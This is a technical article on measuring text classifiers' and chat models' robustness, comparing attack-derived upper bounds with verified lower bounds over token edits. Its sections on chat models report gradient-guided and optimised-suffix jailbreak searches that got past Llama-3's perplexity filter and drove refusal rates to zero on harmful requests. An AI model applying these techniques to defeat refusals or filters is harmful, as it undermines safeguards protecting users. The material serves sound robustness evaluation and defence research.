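# Bracketing the distance to failure of language models: attack upper bounds and verified lower bounds over token edits

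## What is a text's distance to failure, and what does it mean to bracket it?

A text's distance to failure is the smallest number of edits that makes a given language model fail on it. If changing one word of a favourable film review makes a sentiment model call it negative, though the review is as favourable as before, the distance is one. Researchers can rarely compute this number exactly, so they bracket it between an upper and a lower bound that they can compute. A successful attack, which is a search that finds a text on which the model fails, gives the upper bound. A mathematical proof that no change of up to a certain number of edits causes a failure gives the lower bound. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) brackets the distance this way and calls it the "maximum robustness radius". *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification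 through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) does the same with a different measure of distance.

A text's distance to failure is useful because it measures how much the text can be edited before the model fails on it, which test-set accuracy does not show. Distances collected over many texts can bound the probability that the model fails in use.

### Tokens, embeddings and failures

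A tokenizer cuts raw text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent neighbouring pair to the vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair, "ab", becomes a new unit d, which shortens the string to "dcddc". Then "dc" is the most frequent pair and becomes e, which leaves "ede", three tokens in place of eight characters. Real vocabularies are far larger. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) lists 130,560 entries for MiniCPM5-2B and 248,077 entries in use for Qwen3.8.

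The model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of real numbers learned during training. A text is therefore both a sequence of discrete tokens, with nothing between one token and another, and a sequence of vectors in a continuous space. That space contains infinitely many points between any two token embeddings, and almost none of them corresponds to a token.

A classifier maps each text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", usually by computing a score for every label and returning the highest. A generator writes free text by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one with a decoding rule, and repeating the process on the lengthened text. A classifier fails when its label is wrong. For a generator, a judge (a rule, a model or a person) has to decide which outputs count as failures, and if the decoding rule is random, the same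 prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next.

Write F for the failure set, the set of all inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as a failure, and D(x, x′) for the distance between two texts. The distance to failure of a text x is then

d(x) = min{D(x, x′) : x′ ∈ F}.

If the model already fails on x, the distance is zero. If F is empty, the distance is infinite by convention. Even for classifiers, F can be defined in different ways. Yang and colleagues count a text as a failure when the model's label differs from the correct one, while La Malfa and colleagues count it as a failure when the model's label differs from the one it gave the original text. The two definitions agree when the model labels the original text correctly.

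### Why success and proof are not symmetrical

If an attack finds a failing text five edits away from x, then the distance from x to the nearest failing text, d(x), is at most five. The number of edits in the attack's text is called the attack bound U(x), so d(x) ≤ U(x). Anyone can check the bound by running the model once on the failing text, and it holds no matter how the attacker found that text.

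The verified bound L(x), with L(x) ≤ d(x), takes much more work. A proof that the distance is at least five has to cover every text within four edits of x, because any text it missed could be a failure. It doesn't have to check the texts one by one.

A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the search may have missed a failing text. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) stress this for chat models in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, and their measurements show how much can depend on the search. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, behind a filter that screens out improbable-looking prompts. Within 100 search steps, they got past its refusals on an average of 88% of 50 harmful requests. When they reran the attack without making sure that the tokens in the search matched the tokens the model finally read, success fell to 9.3%. One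 extra space can cause such a mismatch. The model and its defence had not changed, so the failing texts around each request were the same in both runs, but an evaluator who had only the second attack would have thought the system was robust.

Verification papers usually report a certified radius r, meaning that no text within distance r is a failure. When distance counts whole edits, the next possible value is r + 1, so a certified radius of r gives L(x) = r + 1. Yang and colleagues' maximum robustness radius is the largest radius with no failures inside it, which is d(x) − 1. If a failing text is four substitutions away, their radius is at most three and the distance to failure is at most four, so a comparison that mixes the two quantities is off by one. A continuous distance has no next value, so a certified radius of r gives L(x) = r.

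### Three ways to measure the same edit

Everything so far works for any D, but the numbers depend heavily on which D we choose. Take the sentence "the water is hot" and treat each word as one token.

Substitution distance, written ℓ0, is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines Levenshtein distance recursively. If the two texts begin with the same symbol, their distance is the distance between what remains after removing that symbol from both. Otherwise, it is one plus the smallest distance that remains after a single deletion, insertion or substitution at the start of one text.

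The third option is to measure how far the vectors move. La Malfa and colleagues compute either the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the original and replacement words or the largest change in any one coordinate. In an invented example that uses straight-line distance, "hot" has the vector (1, 1), "cold" has (1, 2) and "Tuesday" has (4, 5).

| Changed text | Substitution distance | Levenshtein distance | Distance between embeddings |
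|---|---|---|---|
| the water is cold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the water is Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| the water is very hot | 2, after padding | 1 | depends on the padding vector |
| water is hot | 4, after padding | 1 | depends on the padding vector |

Substitution distance is defined only for texts of equal length, so comparing texts of different lengths requires padding the shorter one with filler tokens at the end. Deleting "the" from the start of a four-word text then shifts every later word by one place, and all four positions differ although a reader sees one small change. Levenshtein distance counts the deletion as a single edit, but many verification methods assume a fixed-length input and so can handle only substitutions.

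For two texts of equal length, Levenshtein distance never exceeds substitution distance, since substitutions are among the edits it allows. A proof that no text within Levenshtein distance 2 fails therefore also covers every text within two substitutions, but a proof about substitutions does not cover insertions and deletions. Upper bounds from attacks carry over only from substitution distance to Levenshtein distance, so a failing text three substitutions away shows that the Levenshtein distance to failure is at most three.

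The distance also depends on the unit of counting. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count character edits, so "hot" and "cold" are three edits apart. Character edits don't correspond one-to-one with token edits. Deleting the first letter of Baptista and colleagues' string "abcababc" changes its tokens from e, d, e to b, c, d, e under the same merging rules, so one character edit produces two token edits.

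Measuring an edit by the distance between word embeddings partly accounts for meaning. "Tuesday" is far from "hot", for example. But standard embeddings also place antonyms close together, because they give nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains this with the example of hot and cold water. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes the same problem in attacks that pick replacements from a word's nearest neighbours. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) offers a partial remedy called counter-fitting, which adjusts finished vectors so that known synonyms move together and known antonyms move apart.

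A second difficulty with embeddings affects the lower bound. The set of all points within a given distance of a text includes points that don't correspond to any text. A proof that covers every point also covers the real texts, so its bound is valid, but it may be lower than necessary. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer at (1, 1.5), halfway between "hot" and "cold". No token has that vector, so no user can type it, but it keeps the certified radius below 0.5 even if every actual replacement for "hot" is harmless.

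None of the three distances guarantees that an edit preserves the right answer. If the task is to label water as hot or cold, editing a text labeled hot into "the water is cold" changes the right label, so a model that changes its answer has not failed. Yang and colleagues address this by fixing in advance, for each position, a list of words that should preserve the meaning, and counting only texts built from those lists as possible failures. U and L form a bracket only if both use the same lists. Otherwise, a proof that covers only synonyms can give a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound from an attack that may use any word.

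### Twenty-seven texts

When a text has few enough words, one can list every edited version of it. In the text "truly great film", "really" or "quite" can replace "truly", "good" or "fine" can replace "great", and "movie" or "picture" can replace "film". Each position has three choices, counting the original word, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 texts. All of them are favourable, so the correct label for each is "positive".

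Suppose a crude classifier adds up a score for each word and labels the text "positive" if the total is 5 or more. The scores are 2 for "truly", 1 for "really" and 0 for "quite"; 4 for "great", 3 for "good" and 1 for "fine"; and 2 for "film", 2 for "movie" and 1 for "picture". Each cell below gives the total, with the substitution distance from the original in brackets, and failures are in bold.

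| | film | movie | picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly great | 8 (0) | 8 (1) | 7 (1) |
| truly good | 7 (1) | 7 (2) | 6 (2) |
| truly fine | 5 (1) | 5 (2) | **4 (2)** |
| really great | 7 (1) | 7 (2) | 6 (2) |
| really good | 6 (2) | 6 (3) | 5 (3) |
| really fine | **4 (2)** | **4 (3)** | **3 (3)** |
| quite great | 6 (1) | 6 (2) | 5 (2) |
| quite good | 5 (2) | 5 (3) | **4 (3)** |
| quite fine | **3 (2)** | **3 (3)** | **2 (3)** |

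Suppose an attack finds "quite good picture", which scores 4. That gives U = 3. A careful attacker might try to lower U by restoring the original words one at a time, but "truly good picture", "quite great picture" and "quite good film" all score 5 or more. No single edit can be undone, but the attack has found only a local minimum.

The lower bound comes from checking all six texts at distance 1. The lowest total among them is 5, so all six are positive, the certified radius is 1, and L = 2. The bracket is now 2 ≤ d ≤ 3. Among the twelve texts at distance 2, "really fine film" has a total of 4, which lowers the attack bound to 2. The two bounds are now equal, so d = 2.

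### Four tasks and how hard they are

Yang and colleagues distinguish four tasks that people often refer to collectively as "testing robustness." The table lists each task with its answer in the example and its computational complexity for networks in general.

| Task | What it yields | In the example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure | an attack bound U | any of 8 texts | in NP |
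| Find the nearest failure | the distance d | any of 3 texts, at distance 2 | NP-hard |
| Prove that there is none within a radius | a verified bound L | possible for radius 1, false for radius 2 | in coNP |
| Count the failures | how common they are | 8 of 27 | #P-hard |

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For the first task, the certificate is the failing text itself. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. A counterexample quickly refutes the claim that a region is free of failures, but if the claim is true, it may have no short proof. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the certificates of any problem in NP.

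Much of this goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a standard kind of neural network, whose units pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is in one of two states, so a naive verifier of a network with n units may have to consider 2ⁿ combinations. For the hardness of counting failing inputs, Yang and colleagues rely on *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), which proves #P-hardness for networks restricted to binary values. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, extended the result to general networks. They argue that the construction in *Reluplex* pairs each solution of a logical formula with exactly one failing input, so counting the failing inputs also counts the solutions.

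Counting the failing inputs shows how common failures are, which distance does not. Marzari and colleagues call the share of inputs that fail the violation rate. In the example it is 8/27, or about 30%, but another text could have the same distance of 2 and only one failing neighbour among millions.

The problem is also hard for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* whether any input makes a given transformer encoder, a transformer that reads text without generating it, produce a chosen output. With no limit on input length, no algorithm can answer this for every encoder in a broad class. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, and it is NP-complete if the size of the problem grows in step with the permitted length.

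These statements concern the worst case, and they do not establish that every method must take exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, in less than exponential time, which most of the field had assumed impossible. The speed-up does not extend to NP problems in general, and the new running time is still far from polynomial.

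However, Yang and colleagues prove that for any fixed radius r, a computer can settle the third task in polynomial time by running the model on every text within r substitutions. With n words and at most v candidates for each, there are on the order of (nv)^r such texts. The list of results is also a proof that others can check, whereas a report of "no failures found" alone might only reflect a bug in the verifier.

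How far this goes depends on v. A text of 20 words with five alternatives per word has 147,350 variants within three substitutions, few enough to run the model on each one. If any token from a 100,000-token vocabulary can be substituted at any of 20 positions, there are about two million variants at distance 1, about 1.9 trillion at distance 2 and about 10¹⁸ at distance 3.

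## How do attacks give an upper bound, and how loose is it?

Any failing text that an attack finds gives an upper bound on the distance to failure, but there are too many possible edits to check them all for the nearest failure. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions of a text with W words and T possible replacements for each word. With 20 words and five replacements each, that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts. The number grows much faster if the attacker can choose every token freely. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) estimates about 10¹³⁵ possibilities for 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500.

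An attack runs the model on a tiny share of the possible texts, chosen by a rule of thumb, which affects how far U(x) lies above d(x). The one easy case is an attack that succeeds with a single edit. If the model labels x correctly, d(x) is at least 1, so U(x) = 1 implies d(x) = 1 without further proof.

### A gradient can only propose a swap

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) changes as each number in the input increases. An attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss and still have an image. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so an attacker must either replace a token with another or leave it unchanged.

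Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to guess which jump is best. If g is the gradient of the loss at the old token's embedding, the estimated change in loss from a swap is

(e_new − e_old) · g,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. The estimate is first-order, which means that it assumes the slope at the old token stays the same all the way to the new one.

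Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1, 1) and the loss at a point (u, v) is 4u − u² + v. The gradient at "good" is then (2, 1).

| Replacement | Embedding | e_new − e_old | First-order score | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| solid | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | +2 |
| nice | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

"Fine" has the highest score, but swapping it in makes the model less wrong, because the loss peaks at u = 2 and falls after that. The attacker wants "solid" instead. Many attacks therefore use the score only to make a shortlist. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* describes a loop that picks a random position, takes the k swaps with the best scores, computes the real effect of each, and keeps the best one.

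Even an unreliable score saves a lot of computation. In the earlier 20-token example, trying all the single swaps takes roughly two million model runs. Scoring them all takes one forward run, one backward run to get the gradient, and some fast arithmetic.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, and changed 4.18% on average. It fooled the classifier into giving a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of articles. A search that tried random character changes instead of using the gradient did much worse. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the label from world news to science and technology, so that article's distance to failure is exactly one character.

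### Searching for several edits

Most texts need more than one edit, and many attackers can see the model's scores but not its gradients. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built an attack called TextFooler for this situation. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the correct label's score drops, then goes through the words from largest drop to smallest. For each word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings. It discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a second model. It then runs the target model on the text with each remaining candidate substituted in. If a replacement changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

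On BERT, a widely used transformer for reading text, TextFooler cut accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in an average review of 215. On a set of shorter reviews, averaging 20 words, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words, or about 3 per review.

The order of replacement affects the bound. Take "truly great film" from the earlier example, where a total below 5 is a failure. Deleting "great" lowers the total most, so TextFooler would start by replacing it with "fine", which brings the total to 5. Replacing "truly" with "quite" then brings it to 3. That is a failure after two edits, which is the true distance. A search that leaves "great" until last needs three edits. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which uses BERT itself to propose replacements, reports the same effect on a task where the model decides whether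 one sentence follows from another. The attack changed 8.8% of words when it started with the most important ones, 12.2% in random order and 15.0% when it started with the least important.

TextFooler ranks the words only once and never undoes a replacement. A plain greedy search rechecks every remaining position after each edit. Beam search does this for several texts at once, keeping the b most promising at each step. Population searches keep a larger pool and combine its members. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied a genetic algorithm to synonym attacks. The algorithm changes each text in the pool and then mixes pairs, favouring the texts closest to fooling the model. Particle swarm optimisation also mixes each text with the best ones found so far.

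Earlier papers often introduced a new search and a new list of replacements together, so readers could not tell which had helped. Yoo and colleagues used the software package described in *TextAttack* (2020) to compare the searches on equal terms. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning. The last column covers only texts on which every search succeeded.

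| Search | Success rate | Model runs per broken text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance order, by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.10% |
| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.52% |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.42% |

Reviews in Jin and colleagues' Yelp data average 152 words. At that length, these shares are about eight words for importance order and about four for each of the other two. Since d(x) can't exceed the smaller bound, the importance-order bound is typically at least twice the true distance here. The success rates differ by less than four percentage points, so comparing them would barely reveal this difference between the bounds.

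Larger populations helped less. Across Yoo and colleagues' 15 comparisons, the genetic algorithm beat the eight-text beam search on success rate only once, and it usually needed more model runs. Particle swarm optimisation's success rate was on average 1.2% higher than beam search's, but it took about six times as many runs.

### Editing characters

If a typo is enough to make a model fail, replacing a whole word is a larger change than necessary. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called Charmer that searches over Levenshtein distance directly. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 slots, one for each character and one for each gap between or around them. Changing a filled slot substitutes or deletes a character, and filling a gap inserts one, so every single-character edit is a change to one slot.

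Trying every character in every slot would be slow, so Charmer first puts a space into each slot (or removes the space already there) and keeps the 20 slots where this hurts the model most. It then tries every character in those 20 slots, keeps the most damaging edit and starts again from the new text. It stops when the label changes or when it reaches its limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news articles.

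On BERT and the news-topic data, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of articles with an average of 3.68 character edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 79.0% with an average of 53.18. Much of the gap in edits comes from counting in characters, since replacing one long word can count as ten character edits. In Jin and colleagues' test, TextFooler changed about 22% of the words, or nine words in an average article. Larger models were not much more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also prompted the chat model Llama 2-Chat 7B to classify film reviews, and a faster version of Charmer changed its answer on 95.5% of them with an average of 2.55 character edits.

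Averages like these leave out the texts that the attack failed to break, which can make a weak attack's upper bounds look tight. On a small set of sentence pairs, the faster version averaged 1.36 edits with a success rate of 89.6%, while the full version averaged 1.55 edits with a success rate of 97.0%. The full version's average was higher because it also broke harder texts, which take more edits.

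### Fewest edits or a fixed budget

A minimum-edit attack looks for the failing text with the fewest edits, so it aims at d(x) itself. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit k in advance and looks for any failing text within it, usually by pushing up the loss:

maximise loss(x′) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ k.

An attack that succeeds within a fixed budget of k edits proves that d(x) ≤ k, but the attacker gains nothing by using fewer edits.

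TextFooler and Charmer fall in between. They add one edit at a time and stop at the first success, which keeps the number of edits low without minimising it. La Malfa and colleagues' tree search looks for the minimum, as does an attack by Yang and colleagues. On IMDB reviews, the latter changed 2.87% of the words, while TextFooler changed 8.47% with the same replacements.

Optimised-suffix attacks on chat models add a fixed number of tokens to the end of a request, then repeatedly swap those tokens to make the model more likely to comply. Chen and colleagues write the objective with the distance as a limit and use suffixes of 20 tokens. A successful attack therefore gives U(x) = 20 in Levenshtein distance, because the suffix takes 20 insertions. The true distance might be 20, but it could also be much smaller, such as 2.

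An evaluator could tighten this bound by repeating the attack with ten tokens and then five, or by deleting tokens from a successful suffix while the model still fails. U(x) drops with each success and otherwise stays the same. Suffix length is therefore a weak upper bound that mostly reflects a setting the attacker chose for convenience.

### Which replacements count

The upper bound also depends on which edits the attacker may make. Allowing more replacements can lower d(x) but never raise it, since every failing text built from the shorter list is still available. In the "truly great film" example, the distance is 2. If we keep the same classifier but remove "fine" from the list of replacements for "great", the nearest failure becomes "quite good picture" and the distance rises to 3. If we also remove "good", no failing text is left and the distance is infinite.

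The choice of substitute words matters more in practice than the choice of search. When Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against BERT on Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 39.5% of texts with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, 63.2% with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. The lists came with somewhat different similarity checks, so the words may not explain the whole gap. With HowNet, switching from importance order to particle swarm optimisation raised the success rate by less than five percentage points.

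A single restriction on an attack can greatly reduce the number of upper bounds it finds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the Charmer attack on a classifier with a defence against typos that earlier work had tested under five restrictions. Attackers could not edit a word twice, change its first letter, change its last letter, edit words of fewer than four letters, or insert characters other than lowercase English letters. Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of texts under all five restrictions, and on 98.09% when only the lowercase rule was dropped. An evaluator who kept all five would have found almost no upper bounds and might have concluded that the defence worked.

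Loose rules have the opposite problem of letting through edits that change the right answer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined texts from TextFooler and the genetic attack. In one favourable review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike". BERT classified the edited review as negative, and a reader might well agree, in which case BERT made no error and the edit count isn't an upper bound.

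Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts. Jin and colleagues had reported that human judges found TextFooler's texts similar in meaning and acceptable in grammar. Morris and colleagues blame the wording of such surveys, since people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words. *Elephant in the Room*, another 2020 evaluation, also concludes that most attacks fool the classifier but often produce unnatural text and don't properly preserve the original label.

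Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler's search with stricter checks. Each new word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the word it replaced, the edited sentence needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and the edits could not add grammatical errors. The average meaning score rose to about 4. On five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The table shows how removing one check at a time changed the results on three of these datasets.

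| Checks | Yelp | IMDB | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original checks | 93.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| All three strict checks | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Without the grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| Without the sentence check | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| Without the word check | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |

Under the strict checks, switching to the genetic search raised success on the short reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0% and took more than 160 times as many model runs.

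As with any failed attack, low success under strict checks does not show that BERT is robust to synonyms. Similarity scores measure meaning only crudely, and thresholds this high probably reject some valid synonyms. But most of TextFooler's original successes failed the checks, so the edit counts in older synonym papers are poor evidence about meaning-preserving edits.

Character edits preserve meaning better. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to sort news articles by topic, their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the attacked versions. The same method had far less success with whole words. Under strict limits on meaning and grammar, it fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

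### A test with known answers

Comparing two attacks shows how much looser one upper bound is than the other, but both may be far above the true distance to failure. To check whether an attack misses failures, an evaluator needs cases where a failing input is known to exist. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built such cases by brute force in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

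They took a passage from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of it and recorded which token GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced next. When there were too many sequences to try, they sampled a million at random. They then chose a target token that the model produced with a probability of one in a million. The target was harmless, but it counted as the failure for this test. The attack controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and had to find any sequence that made the model produce the target. Brute force had already shown that such a sequence existed, so every miss meant that the attack had failed to find a known solution.

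Both attacks tested failed in most cases. ARCA, which generalises HotFlip and improves one token at a time, solved 11.1% of the cases. GBDA, which relies on gradients throughout, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

In the same paper, neither attack got toxic output from Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid it, in more than 8% of attempts with up to 30 tokens. After the GPT-2 test, Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attacks were too weak to show whether Vicuna was robust. Without that test, the low success rate could have been taken as evidence of robustness. They conjectured that better attacks would break chat models through text alone.

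The conjecture has held up. With a 20-token suffix, Chen and colleagues reduced the refusal rate of Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to 0% on 50 harmful requests, and they had similar success against several defences. Their task differs from the GPT-2 test, so the results don't give a new pass rate for those cases. They also identified refusals by their wording, which is a weaker test of whether the answers were harmful.

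Chen and colleagues' attack tries token swaps and keeps the ones that work, without using gradients. When they added gradient-based token choice back, success against Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind its filter fell from 88.0% to 42.7% with the same number of steps. The 42.7% is an average of three runs that succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests, so a single run could have given a very different result. Chen and colleagues point out that many defences include non-differentiable steps, which make the first-order score a poor guide. They tested only one model with one filter, and HotFlip's gradient clearly helped on a simple classifier.

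Researchers are only beginning to compare token searches in a standard way. *TROPT* (2026) introduces a software framework for running dozens of existing attacks and recombining their parts, but leaves a comprehensive comparison to future work.

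## How close have the two bounds come on text classifiers?

The attack bound and the verified bound have met for many texts, but mostly those on which the classifier fails after one or two substitutions. The bounds usually still differ when the classifier withstands more substitutions or when researchers measure distance between embeddings.

### Distances between embeddings

La Malfa and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on the distance to failure for small convolutional networks, which apply the same filter to each short run of neighbouring words, and small LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. In most of their tests, they allow only one word to change and measure the straight-line distance between its old and new embeddings.

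They searched for failing texts with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. The first level of the tree has a branch for each word in the text. In each branch, the algorithm samples replacements from the word's nearest neighbours and records the largest drop in the model's confidence. It then extends a promising branch by changing a second word, and occasionally returns to a rarely visited branch in case the first samples there missed a larger drop. A filter removes replacements that don't fit the grammar. In the review "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the label from positive to negative, so the distance between the embeddings of those two words is an upper bound on the review's distance to failure.

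The lower-bound calculation holds all the embeddings fixed except one, which can move anywhere within a distance ε. Linear relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, gives a range containing every score the network can then produce. If the original label wins throughout that range, no replacement within ε changes the label. L(x) is the largest ε for which this check succeeds.

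The large gap between the published averages comes mostly from placeholder values. When the search found no replacement for a word that changed the classifier's label, La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter of the embedding space (the greatest distance possible between two vectors) as the upper bound. This isn't a real upper bound, since there may be no failing replacement at all. On short film reviews with 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, which come from counts of which words occur together, the lower bound averages 0.7% of the diameter and the upper bound 64.6%, but the search found a label-changing replacement for only 37.4% of the words. On IMDB reviews with embeddings learned together with the classifier, 98.6% of the words have the placeholder, and the average upper bound is 0.986.

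Their appendix also gives the average upper bound without placeholders:

| Texts | Embedding (50 dimensions) | Average lower bound, all words | Average upper bound, broken words only | Words broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | learned with the classifier | 0.394 | 0.41 | 1.4% |
| IMDB reviews | GloVe | 0.133 | 0.39 | 5.1% |
| Short film reviews | GloVe | 0.053 | 0.385 | 37.4% |
| Short film reviews | learned with the classifier | 0.029 | 0.444 | 19.9% |
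| News items in seven classes | GloVe | 0.013 | 0.405 | 34.0% |

The bounds now differ by a factor of 1 to about 30. The two averages in the first row are nearly equal, but they cover different words. The few words that the search broke probably have lower bounds well below 0.394, so the gap for those words is probably wider than the table shows.

Better search can't close all of this gap, because the proof also covers the empty space between a word and its nearest usable replacement.

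A lower bound larger than the diameter is a much stronger result, because the certified region then contains every word in the vocabulary. La Malfa and colleagues obtained such bounds for some IMDB reviews, using a convolutional network and embeddings learned together. Replacing any single word of those reviews with any other word, sensible or not, leaves the label unchanged, so the certified radius in substitution distance is 1 and L = 2 without a synonym list. The ten-dimensional embedding has a vocabulary of 88,587 words and the network's input is limited to 100 words, so testing every replacement for one review could take nearly nine million runs of the model.

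The result depends on very small embeddings. On short film reviews, the average lower bound fell from 27.8% of the diameter with five dimensions to 0.2% with a hundred, and BERT uses 768. Small embeddings did not reduce accuracy on IMDB, where the task is only to tell positive reviews from negative ones. But on news articles in four topics, accuracy was 41% with five dimensions and 90% with 100-dimensional GloVe vectors. The bound also weakens when more words can change. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors on the same news articles, the certified change per coordinate was 0.04 for one word, 0.02 for two and 0.008 for five, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of words.

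La Malfa and colleagues also found that an LSTM's lower bounds are smallest for the first words of a text, and concluded that LSTMs are less robust there. That may be true, but small lower bounds are weak evidence for it, because a change to an early word passes through more steps of the network than a change to a late one, and each step can push the proven bound further below the true distance to failure.

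### Running the model on every synonym

Counting substitutions avoids the points between embeddings that correspond to no token. Yang and colleagues tested BERT and a recurrent network, allowing up to five replacements per position, chosen from HowNet and filtered by embedding similarity.

Yang and colleagues' attack is a beam search that also looks ahead. At each step it tests which remaining position would do the most damage if changed next, then tries every replacement there. It stops at the first step that produces a failure, so choosing positions well keeps the number of edits low. On IMDB reviews it fooled BERT on 89.9% of texts with an average of 4.52 substitutions, or 2.87% of the words. TextFooler changed about three times that share, and a particle swarm attack changed 4.31%. Yang and colleagues' attack needed fewer substitutions than both rivals on 498 of 1,000 reviews, and neither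 rival ever needed fewer. On short reviews its advantage over TextFooler was small, at 11.80% of words against 13.96%.

For the lower bound, they ran the model on every text within r substitutions, which takes polynomial time for a fixed r. For each radius, the table shows the share of about 200 sampled texts on which BERT had no failure within that radius.

| Texts | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
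|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 87.34% | 74.09% | 61.52% | not run |
| Short film reviews | 80.00% | 60.00% | 43.50% | 32.50% |
| Sentence pairs | 28.57% | 11.99% | 7.63% | 6.42% |

In the sentence-pair task, BERT predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and only the second sentence may change. That sentence has eight words on average, so four substitutions replace half of it.

Enumeration also gives the exact distance whenever it reaches a failure. On IMDB, the distance is 1 for about 13% of reviews, 2 for another 13% and 3 for another 13%. The remaining 62% have L = 4, and the attack results can be used to estimate their upper bounds roughly. If the attack finds the nearest failure whenever it lies within three substitutions, the overall average of 4.52 implies an average of about 6.4 for the reviews that it broke with more than three. Around half of all reviews would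 then have a bracket from 4 to about 6 or 7, and the tenth that the attack failed to break would have only a lower bound.

The lower bound stops at 4 because certification time grows so quickly with r. Certifying an IMDB review took an average of 3 seconds at r = 1, 247 seconds at r = 2 and 6,448 seconds, or nearly two hours, at r = 3. Finding a failure at r = 3 took 8 seconds, because the program tries the most sensitive positions first and stops as soon as one text fails.

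These times also suggest that the search covered fewer texts than "five synonyms per position" implies. The average IMDB review has 215 words. With five synonyms for every word, it would have about 205 million variants within three substitutions. Checking them all in 6,448 seconds would take more than 30,000 runs of BERT per second, which is hardly plausible. The certified reviews were probably shorter than average or had many words with no accepted synonym. In either case, the 61.52% measures BERT's robustness to a fairly small set of edits.

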